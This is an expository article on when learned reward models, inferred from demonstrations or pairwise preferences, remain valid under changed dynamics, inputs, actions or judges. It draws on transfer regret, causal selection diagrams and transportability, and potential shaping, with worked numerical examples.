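# When a learned objective can be trusted in environments unlike those it was learned in

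## What is learned, what changes, and what counts as success

A learned objective is a reward or preference model fitted to data about what people do or prefer. Engineers use one to choose actions when nobody can write the objective down by hand. The data often come from one setting, the source, while the model is used in another, the target. Economists face much the same problem when they apply a model estimated under one policy to a different policy, as do epidemiologists when they apply the results of a trial in one population to patients elsewhere. Goals that a trained policy may hold implicitly, without an explicit reward model, are a different question.

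### A car on a test track

In an example from *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026), expert drivers demonstrate on a closed test track, and the control system built from their driving has to work on city streets.

The usual formal description of such a task is a Markov decision process. A state is everything relevant about the present moment: the car's position and speed, the other cars, whether the road is wet. An action is something the driver can do, such as brake or steer. The dynamics, written $P(s' \mid s,a)$, give the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$; on wet asphalt, hard braking leads to a skid with some probability. The reward $r(s,a)$ is a number for taking that action in that state. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Finally, a discount factor $\gamma$ between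 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. The value of a policy is its expected discounted total reward:

$$J_P(\pi; r) = \mathbb{E}_{P,\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The best policy is the one that maximises this quantity. The dynamics $P$ and the reward $r$ enter the expression separately, so one can in principle keep $r$ and swap in a new $P$, as any transfer requires.

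In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) list some of what a highway driver trades off: following distance, distance from the curb and from pedestrians, speed, and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. They write that they can both drive competently, but neither can confidently specify a reward $r$ for driving well. They propose treating the reward as a weighted sum of known features and inferring the weights by watching an expert.

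### Two ways to learn an objective

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward from the behaviour of an agent assumed to pursue it. *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (Russell, 1998) introduced the problem, and *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) presented methods for solving it. IRL takes a set of trajectories (sequences of states and actions) and returns a reward under which the observed behaviour is optimal or nearly optimal.

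Many rewards pass this test. Arora and Doshi (2018) point out in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it explains any driving. Much of the later work therefore assumes that the expert maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. The expert then takes better actions more often but still takes worse ones, and the frequencies show how much better the better actions are. This helps a good deal, but demonstrations in one environment still leave a family of candidate rewards, including those related by potential shaping. Potential shaping changes the reward using a number attached to each state, and leaves the best policy in that environment unchanged.

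In the source, the ambiguity can be harmless. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm looks for a policy whose discounted feature totals match the expert's. If the two sets of totals are within $\varepsilon$ of each other, the policies differ in value by at most $\varepsilon$ for every admissible set of weights, including the true one. The learner therefore drives about as well as the expert, even though, as Abbeel and Ng say, it may never find the expert's weights. But the guarantee compares learner and expert under the same dynamics. The algorithm has no feature totals to match in the city, because nobody has observed the expert driving there.

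The other route to an objective starts from comparisons, and it is the common one for language models. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, translate the vocabulary: the prompt is the state and the response is the action. In one of their examples, a user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One response is "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and recommends checking a recent source, and the user prefers it. The Bradley-Terry model turns many such choices into a score $r(x,y)$ for response $y$ to prompt $x$ by assuming that

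$$\Pr(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $y \succ y'$ means that the judge prefers $y$. Equal scores give even odds. A lead of one point gives a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Fitting the model means choosing the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, usually with a penalty for straying far from the model they started with.

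Only differences between scores affect the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so adding a constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt doesn't change the fit. The formula also makes an assumption about how people choose. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that when choices don't follow the formula, fitting yields the closest Bradley-Terry approximation, with closeness weighted by how often each pair appeared in the data. Two teams could therefore ask the same people about different pairs and get different scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, treats the model as a local approximation tied to the responses the judges saw.

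### Why a reward might travel better than a policy

Abbeel and Ng wrote that the whole field of reinforcement learning rests on the presupposition that the reward function, not the policy, is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Arora and Doshi, crediting Russell, explain that a slight change in the environment, such as more noise in the transitions, can make a policy unusable with no straightforward way to revise it, but leaves the reward unchanged.

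Suppose the track drivers begin to brake forty metres before a stop line. A system trained by behavioural cloning, which copies their actions, will also brake at forty metres on a wet street and slide over the line. A reward that penalises crossing the line and braking harshly does not specify a braking distance, so a planner given the wet-road dynamics can calculate a new one.

This is a good argument about the true reward, but the engineer has only an estimate, which may include facts about the track. A reward that penalises travelling fast within forty metres of the line could explain the demonstrations just as well, and it would reproduce the dry-road habit in the rain just as a cloned policy would. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) rightly qualify the old claim in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, writing that a cloned policy is tied to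 its training dynamics, whereas a reward can "in principle" transfer.

### Five things that can change

The city differs from the track in several respects, which do not all threaten a learned objective in the same way.

The dynamics can change while everything else stays the same. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, test this in a small grid world. They learn a reward from two experts, one exposed to a north wind and the other to an east wind, and then plan with it under a south wind. In a second test there is no wind, but each command produces the move that a different command used to produce. The true reward is the same throughout. Hao and colleagues similarly change how patients in a sepsis treatment simulator respond to the same drugs, though they also change how heavily the planner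 discounts the future.

The mix of states or prompts can also change. The laws of motion are the same in the city as on the track, but the city has pedestrians at every corner and the track may have had none. If a reward model misjudges pedestrians, the error hardly matters on the track but matters at every crossing in the city. Similarly, a language model whose raters saw mostly casual questions may have errors about drug doses that start to matter when users ask about them.

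New actions may become available. In *ToolRM*, Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2025) tested how well reward models trained mainly on ordinary text could score tool calls, the structured commands a language model uses to operate external software. Their benchmark has 1,500 requests, each with a correct and an incorrect call. The errors are often small. In one call, for example, a parameter for the number of players is 5 when it should be 6. A reward model passes an item if it scores the correct call higher. Most of the eight general-purpose reward models did poorly, although Agarwal and colleagues had chosen them for their high scores on a standard benchmark of text responses. Large language models prompted to act as judges all scored above 80%, so the task was feasible. The experiment does not isolate the effect of new actions, because the prompts also changed to include a catalogue of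 tools. In practice, too, new actions will usually come with other changes.

The policy that produces the inputs can also change, even when the outside world does not. Human drivers rarely put a car sideways across two lanes, so their demonstrations contain little information about how bad that is, but a planner searching for high reward may well try it. In RLHF, judges compare responses from an early version of the language model. Training against a reward model fitted to those comparisons then moves the language model towards different kinds of responses. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the resulting error decision-dependent, because optimisation determines where the reward model has to extrapolate.

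Last, the people who judge can change. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) objects to fitting one reward model to a limited pool of annotators and then deploying it to billions of users in other cultures and at later dates. It is a position paper, and the passage argues against the practice without measuring the damage. In the other cases, the true reward stays the same, but the estimate of it may be wrong where it now matters. When the judges change, the true reward may change too, so even a perfect estimate of the old one is no protection.

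### Transfer regret

Arora and Doshi recommend measuring failure by comparing the value of the learned policy with that of the best policy, both calculated under the true reward. They explain that comparing the learned and true rewards state by state is misleading. Doubling every reward changes all the numbers without changing the best policy, whereas an error confined to a few states can produce very different behaviour. Counting the states in which the two policies disagree is little better, because a single disagreement may be dangerous, for example at a pedestrian crossing.

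Transfer regret applies this idea in the target. Let $r^*$ be the true reward and $\hat r$ the learned one. Under target dynamics $P$, let $\pi^*_P$ be the best policy for $r^*$ and $\hat\pi_P$ the best policy for $\hat r$. Then

$$\mathrm{Regret}_P(\hat r) = J_P(\pi^*_P; r^*) - J_P(\hat\pi_P; r^*)$$

If the best possible policy for driving in a city scores 100 and the policy planned from the learned reward scores 92, the regret is 8. Both policies drive the same streets, so the difficulty of driving in that city does not by itself count against the learned reward.

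Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour define success in terms of regret. A learned reward is $\varepsilon$-transferable to a set of dynamics if its regret is at most $\varepsilon$ under every member of the set, and exactly transferable if $\varepsilon$ can be zero. They allow the margin because exact transfer is unrealistic with finitely many demonstrations. Villin and colleagues use the same worst-case standard, under which a reward that works in ninety-nine cities but fails badly in the hundredth does not count as a success.

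The value in both papers includes the bonus for randomness mentioned earlier, which guarantees a unique best policy. Without it, a learned reward of zero would make every policy "best", and the regret would depend on which one was chosen. Since $\varepsilon$ is in units of total reward, small losses at each step add up. With a discount factor of 0.99, losing 0.01 at every step gives a regret of 1.

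The sepsis experiment shows how far reward error and regret can come apart. With little source data and the least random target policy they tested, one of Hao and colleagues' methods had a mean squared reward error of 18.6, against 5.6 for the standard two-stage approach. Its regret was nonetheless marginally lower, 0.168 against 0.171. (That method estimates the reward and the target values jointly, so its policy does not come from the reward estimate alone.)

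A serious drawback of regret is that computing it requires the true reward, which people who need to learn a reward don't have. Researchers can compute it in a simulator, where they wrote $r^*$ themselves. The engineer sending a car into the city doesn't have $r^*$ and has to argue from assumptions that the regret will be small.

### Threats and licences

External validity concerns which other populations and settings a finding applies to. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complain that the literature on it consists mainly of "threats", or explanations of what may go wrong when researchers apply a result elsewhere. They say it seldom contains "licensing assumptions", formal conditions that, if true, would justify applying the result there.

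Pearl and Bareinboim offer three reasons for the imbalance. Someone who cites threats looks prudent, while someone who looks for licensing assumptions risks being suspected of endorsing them. An explicit assumption also attracts criticism, because stating it exactly makes it easier to imagine how it might fail. They write, "Researchers prefer therefore to declare threats in public and make assumptions in private." Finally, researchers can describe threats in plain English with a few anecdotes, but to state assumptions they need a formal language for saying what an environment is and how two environments differ. Pearl and Bareinboim use selection diagrams for this, which are causal diagrams with extra nodes marking the mechanisms that may differ between two settings.

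They study the effects of treatments, not rewards, but the distinction carries over easily to rewards. Each of the five changes is stated below, first as a threat and then as an assumption that would address it.

| What changes | Threat | Licensing assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | The streets may be wet | The true reward is the same function in both settings, and the source data fix every part of it that affects choices in the target |
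| Mix of states or prompts | The city has more pedestrians | Every kind of case that matters in the target had some chance of appearing in the source data |
| Available actions | The car may have new controls | The reward of a new action depends only on features whose weights the source data fix |
| Policy producing the inputs | The planner may find odd manoeuvres | The error of the learned reward stays below a known bound wherever the new policy can lead |
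| People who judge | Passengers may not want what the test drivers wanted | Both groups share one reward, or differ in a way that someone has measured |

An engineer can challenge each of the assumptions, and sometimes test it, though the assumptions may well be false. The threats are all true but give the engineer nothing to check. For example, Hao and colleagues and Villin and colleagues both assume that the reward is the same across environments. A professional driver who corners hard on an empty track, but would never do so near a school, violates this assumption if the recorded states leave out who else is nearby. Adding that variable may restore the assumption, but track data alone will not show how much weight the driver gives it.

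## Causal diagrams that state what two settings share

The claim that two settings share a reward is a claim about how people form their judgements. Researchers can use selection diagrams to calculate what follows from it. Pearl and Bareinboim's examples involve a medical trial in Los Angeles and patients in New York, but the same reasoning applies to ratings and rewards.

### Observing a treatment and imposing one

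A structural causal model gives each variable a function that computes its value from its direct causes and unrecorded background factors. The model also includes a probability distribution over the background factors. A causal diagram leaves out the specific functions and probabilities. It has an arrow from $A$ to $B$ if $A$ appears in the function for $B$, and a dashed two-headed arrow between variables that share an unrecorded cause.

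The do-operator describes an intervention, written $do(X=x)$, by replacing the function for $X$ with the constant $x$ and leaving the other functions unchanged. The distribution $P(y \mid do(x))$ describes outcomes if everyone received treatment $x$, whereas $P(y \mid x)$ describes outcomes among the people who happened to receive it.

The treatment with the higher recovery rate in a clinic's records can be the worse one to give everyone. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) describes a clinic whose physicians give treatment A to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment B to everyone else. Under A, the youngest 40% of patients would recover. Under B, fewer would, say the youngest 30%. The clinic's records make B look far better, because 37.5% of the patients who received it recovered and none of those who received A did. Yet giving everyone A would cure 40% of patients,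 and giving everyone B only 30%. A randomised trial avoids this mistake because it assigns treatments by chance rather than by physicians' choice.

### From Los Angeles to New York

Suppose researchers have run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and know $P(y \mid do(x), z)$, the distribution of outcomes under each treatment at each value of a third variable $z$. In New York, where $z$ has a different distribution, they can only collect observational data. They want to know $P^*(y \mid do(x))$, the distribution of outcomes under each treatment in New York. The right way to adjust the Los Angeles results depends on what $z$ is.

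Let $z$ be age, and suppose the cities differ only in their mix of ages. Then

$$\begin{aligned} P^*(y \mid do(x)) &= \sum_z P^*(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z \mid do(x)) \\ &= \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z) \end{aligned}$$

The top line only splits the population by age. The bottom line assumes that treatment doesn't change anyone's age, so $P^*(z \mid do(x))$ equals $P^*(z)$. It also assumes that people of the same age respond alike in both cities, so the age-specific results from Los Angeles also apply to New York.

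Suppose the treatment raises the chance of recovery by 0.10 for the young and by 0.30 for the old. If Los Angeles is 70% young and 30% old, the average effect there is $0.7 \times 0.10 + 0.3 \times 0.30 = 0.16$. If New York is 40% young and 60% old, the average effect there is $0.4 \times 0.10 + 0.6 \times 0.30 = 0.22$.

Now let $z$ be language proficiency. It affects neither treatment nor outcome, but it goes along with age, which neither study recorded. New Yorkers turn out to be more proficient. If the reason is that they acquire language skills earlier in life, and the two cities have the same mix of ages, the difference has nothing to do with how people respond to treatment. The Los Angeles result applies as it stands:

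$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = P(y \mid do(x))$$

Reweighting by proficiency would introduce an error here. Suppose half of Los Angeles is proficient, and this half has as many old people as young, so its average effect is 0.20. The other half is 90% young and has an average effect of 0.12. If 80% of New Yorkers are proficient, reweighting gives $0.8 \times 0.20 + 0.2 \times 0.12 = 0.184$, but the true effect is still 0.16. Proficient New Yorkers are younger on average than proficient Angelenos, so the average effect among proficient Angelenos doesn't apply to them.

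New Yorkers might instead be more proficient because they are older. If proficiency depended on age exactly as it does in Los Angeles, an 80% proficiency rate would imply that 93% of New Yorkers were old, and the average effect would be 0.286. So the same proficiency rate is compatible with an effect of either 0.16 or 0.286, and reweighting by proficiency gives neither value.

Finally, let $z$ be a biomarker on the causal path, such as cholesterol level. The drug affects heart disease partly by changing cholesterol and partly in other ways, and the cities differ in how strongly people's cholesterol responds to it. Unrecorded factors may influence both who takes the drug and who gets heart disease, but none influences both drug-taking and cholesterol. Splitting the population by $z$ works as before, and the Los Angeles results at each cholesterol level still carry over. But the drug changes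 $z$, so $P^*(z \mid do(x))$ no longer reduces to $P^*(z)$. It equals $P^*(z \mid x)$, the cholesterol levels of New Yorkers who already take $x$, because no hidden factor distorts that comparison. The formula is therefore

$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z \mid x)$$

Suppose people on the drug avoid heart disease with probability 0.9 if their cholesterol is low and 0.5 if it is high. The drug produces low cholesterol in 80% of Angelenos but only 50% of New Yorkers, so 82% of treated Angelenos avoid the disease, compared with 70% of treated New Yorkers. Applying the age formula here would mean weighting these probabilities by cholesterol levels among all New Yorkers, treated or not. If few New Yorkers take the drug and only 20% have low cholesterol, the result would be 58% instead of 70%.

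### Selection diagrams and the test for transport

A selection diagram starts from the causal diagram that the two settings share. It adds a node $S$ pointing to each variable whose function or background factors may differ between them. In the age example, $S$ points to age. In the language example, it points to proficiency but not to age, and in the biomarker example, to cholesterol. Leaving $S$ off a variable means assuming that the same mechanism sets that variable in both settings. An analyst who puts an $S$ on every variable has assumed no shared mechanism, and so can learn nothing about the target from the source.

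An effect is transportable if the diagram, the source experiments and the observations from both settings together determine it uniquely, so that any two models that agree on all of these also agree on $P^*(y \mid do(x))$. The expression that computes the effect is called a transport formula, and the Los Angeles examples have three different ones.

To find such formulas, Pearl and Bareinboim use the do-calculus, three rules for rewriting probabilities that contain a $do$. The first adds or removes an observation, the second exchanges an action for an observation, and the third adds or removes an action. Each rule applies only when the diagram implies a particular independence between variables. Because the settings differ only through $S$, the target effect is $P(y \mid do(x), s^*)$, where $s^*$ selects the target. The effect is transportable if the rules turn this into an expression in which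 no term contains both $S$ and a $do$. Researchers can then estimate the terms without $S$ from the source trial, and the terms without a $do$ by observing people in the target.

Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, prove that the rules are complete for effects of the form $P^*(y \mid do(x))$, meaning that if the rules cannot produce a formula, none exists. Their algorithm takes a selection diagram and returns either the formula or the part of the diagram that makes one impossible. After a failure, only further data or further assumptions can help. Pearl and Bareinboim point out that such assumptions may be available, because the method allows any variable to modify any effect. Assuming that effects simply add up, for example, can sometimes make more results transportable.

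The smallest case where transport is impossible has a treatment $X$, an outcome $Y$, an unrecorded cause $U$ of both, and an $S$ pointing to $Y$. Bareinboim and Pearl prove the impossibility with two models. In both, $U$ is a fair coin, and $X$ equals $U$ unless someone intervenes. In the source, both models set $Y$ to 1 exactly when $X$ and $U$ differ, so they agree on every observation and experiment there. In the target, one model sets $Y$ to 1 exactly when $X$ and $U$ match, while the other always sets $Y$ to 1. Without intervention, $X$ always equals $U$, so everyone in the target has $Y=1$ under either model. But imposing $X=1$ on the whole target population would give $Y=1$ for half of it under the first model and all of it under the second. Because the two models produce the same data but different effects, no formula can compute the effect from those data.

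In that case a single diagram does not determine the answer. The data may not determine which diagram is correct either. Pearl and Bareinboim observe that any joint distribution of treatment, outcome and $z$ that can arise when $z$ is a proxy for unrecorded age can also arise when $z$ is age itself. The two diagrams fit the same data, yet one requires reweighting and the other rules it out. Justifying transport therefore requires knowledge of mechanisms, namely what $z$ is and why it differs between the settings.

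### A diagram for a learned reward

Nothing in this argument requires the outcome to be a disease. It could be a judgement, such as a passenger's rating of a stretch of driving or a rater's score for a language model's response. A simple diagram would then look like this:

```
policy ────┐
           ├──► states reached ──► what the judge sees ──► judgement
dynamics ──┘                                                   ▲
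                                      judge's traits ──────────┘
```

The policy and the dynamics determine which states the car reaches. The judge sees part of what happened, perhaps a ten-second clip, and gives a judgement that depends on both what they saw and personal traits such as caution or expertise. The setting (track or city) is $S$, which may point to any of these variables.

The function $g(v,h)$ is the average judgement that people with traits $h$ give when shown $v$. It is the part of the diagram closest to a reward. An engineer can estimate it by assigning items to judges at random, as a trial assigns treatments. If judges choose their own items, or specialists receive all the hard cases, hidden factors can distort the estimate, as they did in Park and Lee's clinic.

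| Missing arrow | What its absence permits |
|---|---|
| Setting to judgement | Reusing $g(v,h)$, because the same kind of judge shown the same thing gives the same judgement on average |
| Dynamics to judgement | Reusing $g(v,h)$ after the dynamics change |
| Setting to what the judge sees | Attaching the source scores to states, and not only to the judge's view of them |
| Setting to judge's traits | Reusing the average over judges without recording their traits |

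The table has no row for an arrow from the setting to the dynamics or to the states reached, because both may differ freely between settings. The old argument that rewards transfer better than policies is sound on this point.

The arrow from dynamics to judgement is easy to overlook. A passenger may rate early braking highly because he knows the car's stopping distance on a dry road. His ratings then depend on the dynamics, so they will mislead a planner in the rain even though he still wants the same thing. When the data are demonstrations, the arrow is always present because an expert driver chooses actions with the dynamics in mind. Inverse reinforcement learning therefore has to separate the influence of the dynamics from that of the driver's objective.

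### Average ratings and the function that assigns them

An average rating transfers to a new setting differently from the function that assigns ratings. Suppose passengers rate a manoeuvre 9 on an empty road and 4 near pedestrians. If 90% of the scenes on the track are empty, the average rating there is 8.5. If half the scenes in the city are empty, the average there is 6.5. Predicting the city's average from the track ratings requires reweighting them by the city's mix of scenes, as in the age example. But a planner needs the rating for each kind of scene, and those ratings carry over without reweighting.

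Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, make the same distinction for one-step decisions, in which a learner sees a context, picks an action and receives a reward. The best action in each context stays the same if only the mix of contexts changes, but the best policy may change completely if the reward for an action in a given context changes. They attach two conditions to the first case. The policy must be free to choose separately for every context, because restricting it forces a compromise between contexts, and the best compromise depends on the mix. The source data must also cover the contexts that are common in the target.

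A reward model that ignores who is judging complicates the picture, because its score for $v$ is itself an average over judges:

$$\bar g(v) = \sum_h g(v,h)\, P(h)$$

(This assumes that every kind of judge had the same chance of seeing $v$.) Suppose bold passengers rate fast driving 8 and cautious ones rate it 2, while everyone rates slow driving 5. A panel of test drivers that is 80% bold gives fast driving an average of 6.8, so a planner will drive fast. If only 30% of the city's passengers are bold, the average there is 3.8 and the planner should drive slowly, even though each kind of passenger gives the same ratings as before. An engineer who has recorded boldness can correct for this by replacing $P(h)$ with the city's $P^*(h)$, but one who has recorded only a proxy for boldness, such as age, has the same problem as the researchers with the language test.

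Even when two settings share $g$, a model that fits the source judgements well may not have learned it. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car trained in sunny California that comes to associate a blue sky with safety. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) constructs a numerical case with two sources and a target. One classifier uses the direct causes of the outcome and an extra variable that shares a hidden cause with the outcome. Its error is 1% and 4% in the sources but 49% in the target, where the mechanism behind the extra variable has changed.

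In this example, the obvious remedy of using only the direct causes gives an error of 20% in all three settings. A classifier that uses only an effect of the outcome has errors of 3% and 5% in the sources and 4% in the target. Its error stays low in the target because the mechanism producing that effect is the same in all three settings. The example shows that low error in several sources does not guarantee low error in the target, and that a stable feature need not be a cause of the outcome. Jalaldoust and colleagues chose the numbers to make the point, so the example can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

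### Several sources, and bounds where no formula exists

Later work allows more than one source. In *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, Pearl (2012) complains that the usual methods for combining studies take weighted averages, "averaging apples and oranges to infer properties of bananas". He proposes taking from each study only the mechanisms it shares with the target. Liao and colleagues give a formula of this kind. Let $w$ be something that the action $a$ affects and that in turn affects the reward $y$. If source 1 shares with the target the way $w$ produces rewards, and source 2 shares the way actions produce $w$, then in context $x$

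$$\mathbb{E}^*[\,y \mid x, a\,] = \sum_w \mathbb{E}^{(1)}[\,y \mid x, a, w\,]\; P^{(2)}(w \mid x, a)$$

For the car, $w$ could be the size of the jolt when it brakes. A dry-road study with passengers would show how people rate jolts, and a wet-road test without passengers would show how large a jolt each manoeuvre produces. Neither study alone could predict how passengers would rate braking on a wet road. This formula assumes that the records omit nothing that affected both actions and rewards. Most of Liao and colleagues' paper deals with data that have such omissions, and extends the approach to decisions over many steps. The extended method requires additional variables that help separate cause from coincidence, and numerical experiments support it.

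Other recent papers apply causal diagrams to reinforcement learning more broadly. In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) treat any environment as a collection of separate mechanisms, argue that every standard problem in the field already implicitly encodes such a model, and extend inverse reinforcement learning to environments with a known causal diagram. In *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits*, Park and Lee (2025) consider a learner that can still experiment in the target environment. The learner uses data from other environments to bound the reward of each action before trying any. Park and Lee prove that the learner's total loss grows more slowly than the number of trials.

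This work is useful progress, but most of it treats the reward as a recorded outcome, like recovery from an illness. Someone who has only comparisons or demonstrations needs a further assumption about how these reveal the reward, and a selection diagram doesn't supply it.

When no formula exists, one can still look for the range of possible answers, which may be narrow enough for a decision. Jalaldoust and colleagues call this partial transportability. They search over all models compatible with the diagram and the source data for the worst value of the target quantity, such as a classifier's error.

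Sometimes the range is too wide to help. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes an AI system that chooses between two treatments and knows exactly what each does in its current environment. An observer sees its decisions and the results, and wants to predict which treatment it would choose for patients whose blood pressure a second drug holds fixed. The paper constructs two models of the world that the system might have. Both match everything the observer has seen, but they imply opposite choices. The advantage the system expects from one treatment over the other could lie anywhere between −0.4 and +0.8, on a scale where outcomes run from 0 to 1. The observer knows what the system is trying to maximise, so the uncertainty comes entirely from what the system believes about an environment in which nobody has watched it act.

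Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues (2026), in *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions*, add that a transport formula is no use without target data. Their method needs neither. The analyst states how far the differing mechanisms may have shifted, and the method returns an interval that holds for every target within that limit. In simulations and on an ecological data set, the intervals contained the true value when the limit was large enough to cover the actual shift. The general interval was sometimes too wide to be informative, but a version that also uses the expected direction of the shift was several times tighter. The analyst still has to justify the limit with something other than the source data.

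### When nobody can draw the diagram

One objection is that nobody can draw these diagrams for realistic settings. A researcher can list a few causes of recovery from an illness, but it is much harder to list what makes a rater prefer one essay to another, let alone say which of those causes differ between two countries.

Pearl and Bareinboim concede that their method requires the analyst to know where the two populations may differ, and that this demands more than drawing a diagram for one population. But they argue that any serious causal study of observational data needs similar knowledge, because the analyst always has to judge the influence of omitted factors. Where the knowledge is incomplete, the analysis still shows which missing pieces matter.

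Refusing to draw the diagram doesn't remove the assumptions. A developer who deploys a reward model unchanged in a new country has assumed that the setting affects neither the raters' traits nor the way they judge, even if no one wrote that down. An analyst who is unsure whether an arrow or an $S$ belongs in the diagram can add it, which weakens the assumptions, and check whether a formula still exists.

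Algorithms can infer part of the diagram from data, which Bareinboim and Pearl suggest doing where knowledge is lacking. Observational data generally fit many diagrams, so Park and Lee (2026) keep every set of interventions that could be optimal under at least one diagram that fits the data. This is safer than relying on a single diagram, but it leaves more actions to try.

For language models, the objection still has some force despite these replies. The diagram treats "what the judge sees" as one variable, but it is an entire document. The completeness results also assume that the source distributions are fully known, whereas raters have seen only a tiny fraction of possible documents. If the diagram has no arrow from setting to judgement, a developer can reuse $g$ for the kinds of document that raters have judged, but still has no scores for the kinds they have never seen.

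## Why behaviour in one environment leaves the reward ambiguous

A selection diagram can justify reusing a reward under new dynamics, but the reward must be known first. Even unlimited demonstrations in a single environment may not show whether an expert chose an action for its own sake or for where it leads. A driver who always turns left at a junction may like turning left, or may like the place the left-hand road leads to. If roadworks divert that road somewhere else, the two explanations predict different turns.

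### Potential shaping

Potential shaping makes this ambiguity precise. Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. Then pay the agent $\gamma\Phi(s')$ for arriving in $s'$ and charge it $\Phi(s)$ for leaving $s$:

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The agent receives $\gamma\Phi(s')$ on arrival, and the charge for leaving $s'$ one step later, after discounting, is the same amount. Each payment therefore cancels the next charge, and only the first charge is left:

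$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

A policy can't influence its starting state, so shaping of this form changes the value of every policy by the same amount and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues credit the idea to Ng and colleagues, who proved in 1999 that such shaping preserves the best policies in every environment.

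That sounds like good news for transfer, but it requires a reward that depends on the next state. Many IRL methods learn a reward $r(s,a)$ on state-action pairs, which has to use the average payment on arrival instead:

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The source dynamics $P$ are now part of the reward. If an engineer moves $r'$ to a target with dynamics $P^*$, the agent still receives payments for the states it would have reached in the source, while paying charges for the states it actually leaves. The two no longer cancel. Apart from the usual constant, planning with $r'$ in the target amounts to planning with

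$$r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}\big[P(s' \mid s,a)-P^*(s' \mid s,a)\big]\,\Phi(s')$$

The second term is zero wherever the dynamics are the same. Where they differ, it can favour one action over another, so the best policy can change.

### An example with three states

From a start state, action L leads to state X and action R leads to state Y. Both X and Y are absorbing, so the agent stays there forever, and its only action there is to wait. The discount factor is 0.9. The true reward is 1 for taking L and 0 for everything else.

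Now let X have a potential of −10 and the other two states a potential of 0. The shaped reward, which an IRL algorithm could just as well have learned, is

- for L, $1 + 0.9 \times (-10) - 0 = -8$
- for R, $0$
- for each step of waiting in X, $0 + 0.9 \times (-10) - (-10) = 1$
- for each step of waiting in Y, $0$.

The true reward is positive at L itself, whereas the learned reward is negative at L but positive afterwards. Receiving 1 per step forever is worth $1/(1-0.9) = 10$, so in the source the total value of L under the learned reward is $-8 + 0.9 \times 10 = 1$, the same as under the true reward.

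Then someone swaps the destinations, so that L leads to Y and R leads to X.

| Choice | Value under the true reward | Value under the learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| L in the source | 1 | −8 + 9 = 1 |
| R in the source | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| L after the swap | 1 | −8 + 0 = −8 |
| R after the swap | 0 | 0 + 9 = 9 |

The planner now chooses R by a wide margin. Its transfer regret is 1, the largest possible here, even though the learned reward fitted the source environment perfectly.

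The potential of −10 at X causes a large reversal, but any potential there below about −0.56 would also cause one. With a positive potential, the planner still makes the right choice. At +10, for instance, L is worth 10 after the swap and R is worth −9. Ambiguity in the reward can therefore lead to failure, but doesn't always.

A smaller change in dynamics than a complete swap can cause the same error. Suppose that in the target each action leads to the other action's destination 6% of the time. With a potential of −10 at X, L is then worth 0.46 under the learned reward and R is worth 0.54, so the planner again wrongly chooses R. With a potential of −100, a 0.6% chance of reaching the other destination would be enough.

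The example depends on allowing rewards after arrival. Skalse and colleagues set the potential to zero at terminal states, where the task is over and no more reward can follow. An engineer who knew that X and Y were terminal could rule out the learned reward immediately, because only the potential at the start would be free, and changing it shifts L and R by the same amount.

### What each kind of data can settle

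Some data narrow the choice of rewards much more than others. Skalse and colleagues work out which rewards remain possible given unlimited data of each kind, assuming the learner is right about the process that produced the data. (Wrong models of behaviour add further errors.) Their results below are for rewards on state-action pairs and cover only the parts of the environment that the data reach.

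| Data | What remains open | Do they separate the two rewards in the example? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | Every change that keeps the same actions optimal | No |
| Boltzmann-rational behaviour | Potential shaping | No |
| Entropy-regularised behaviour | Potential shaping | No |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Potential shaping with one potential for all start states | No |
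| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | Nothing | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | The scale, and in some environments much more | Yes |

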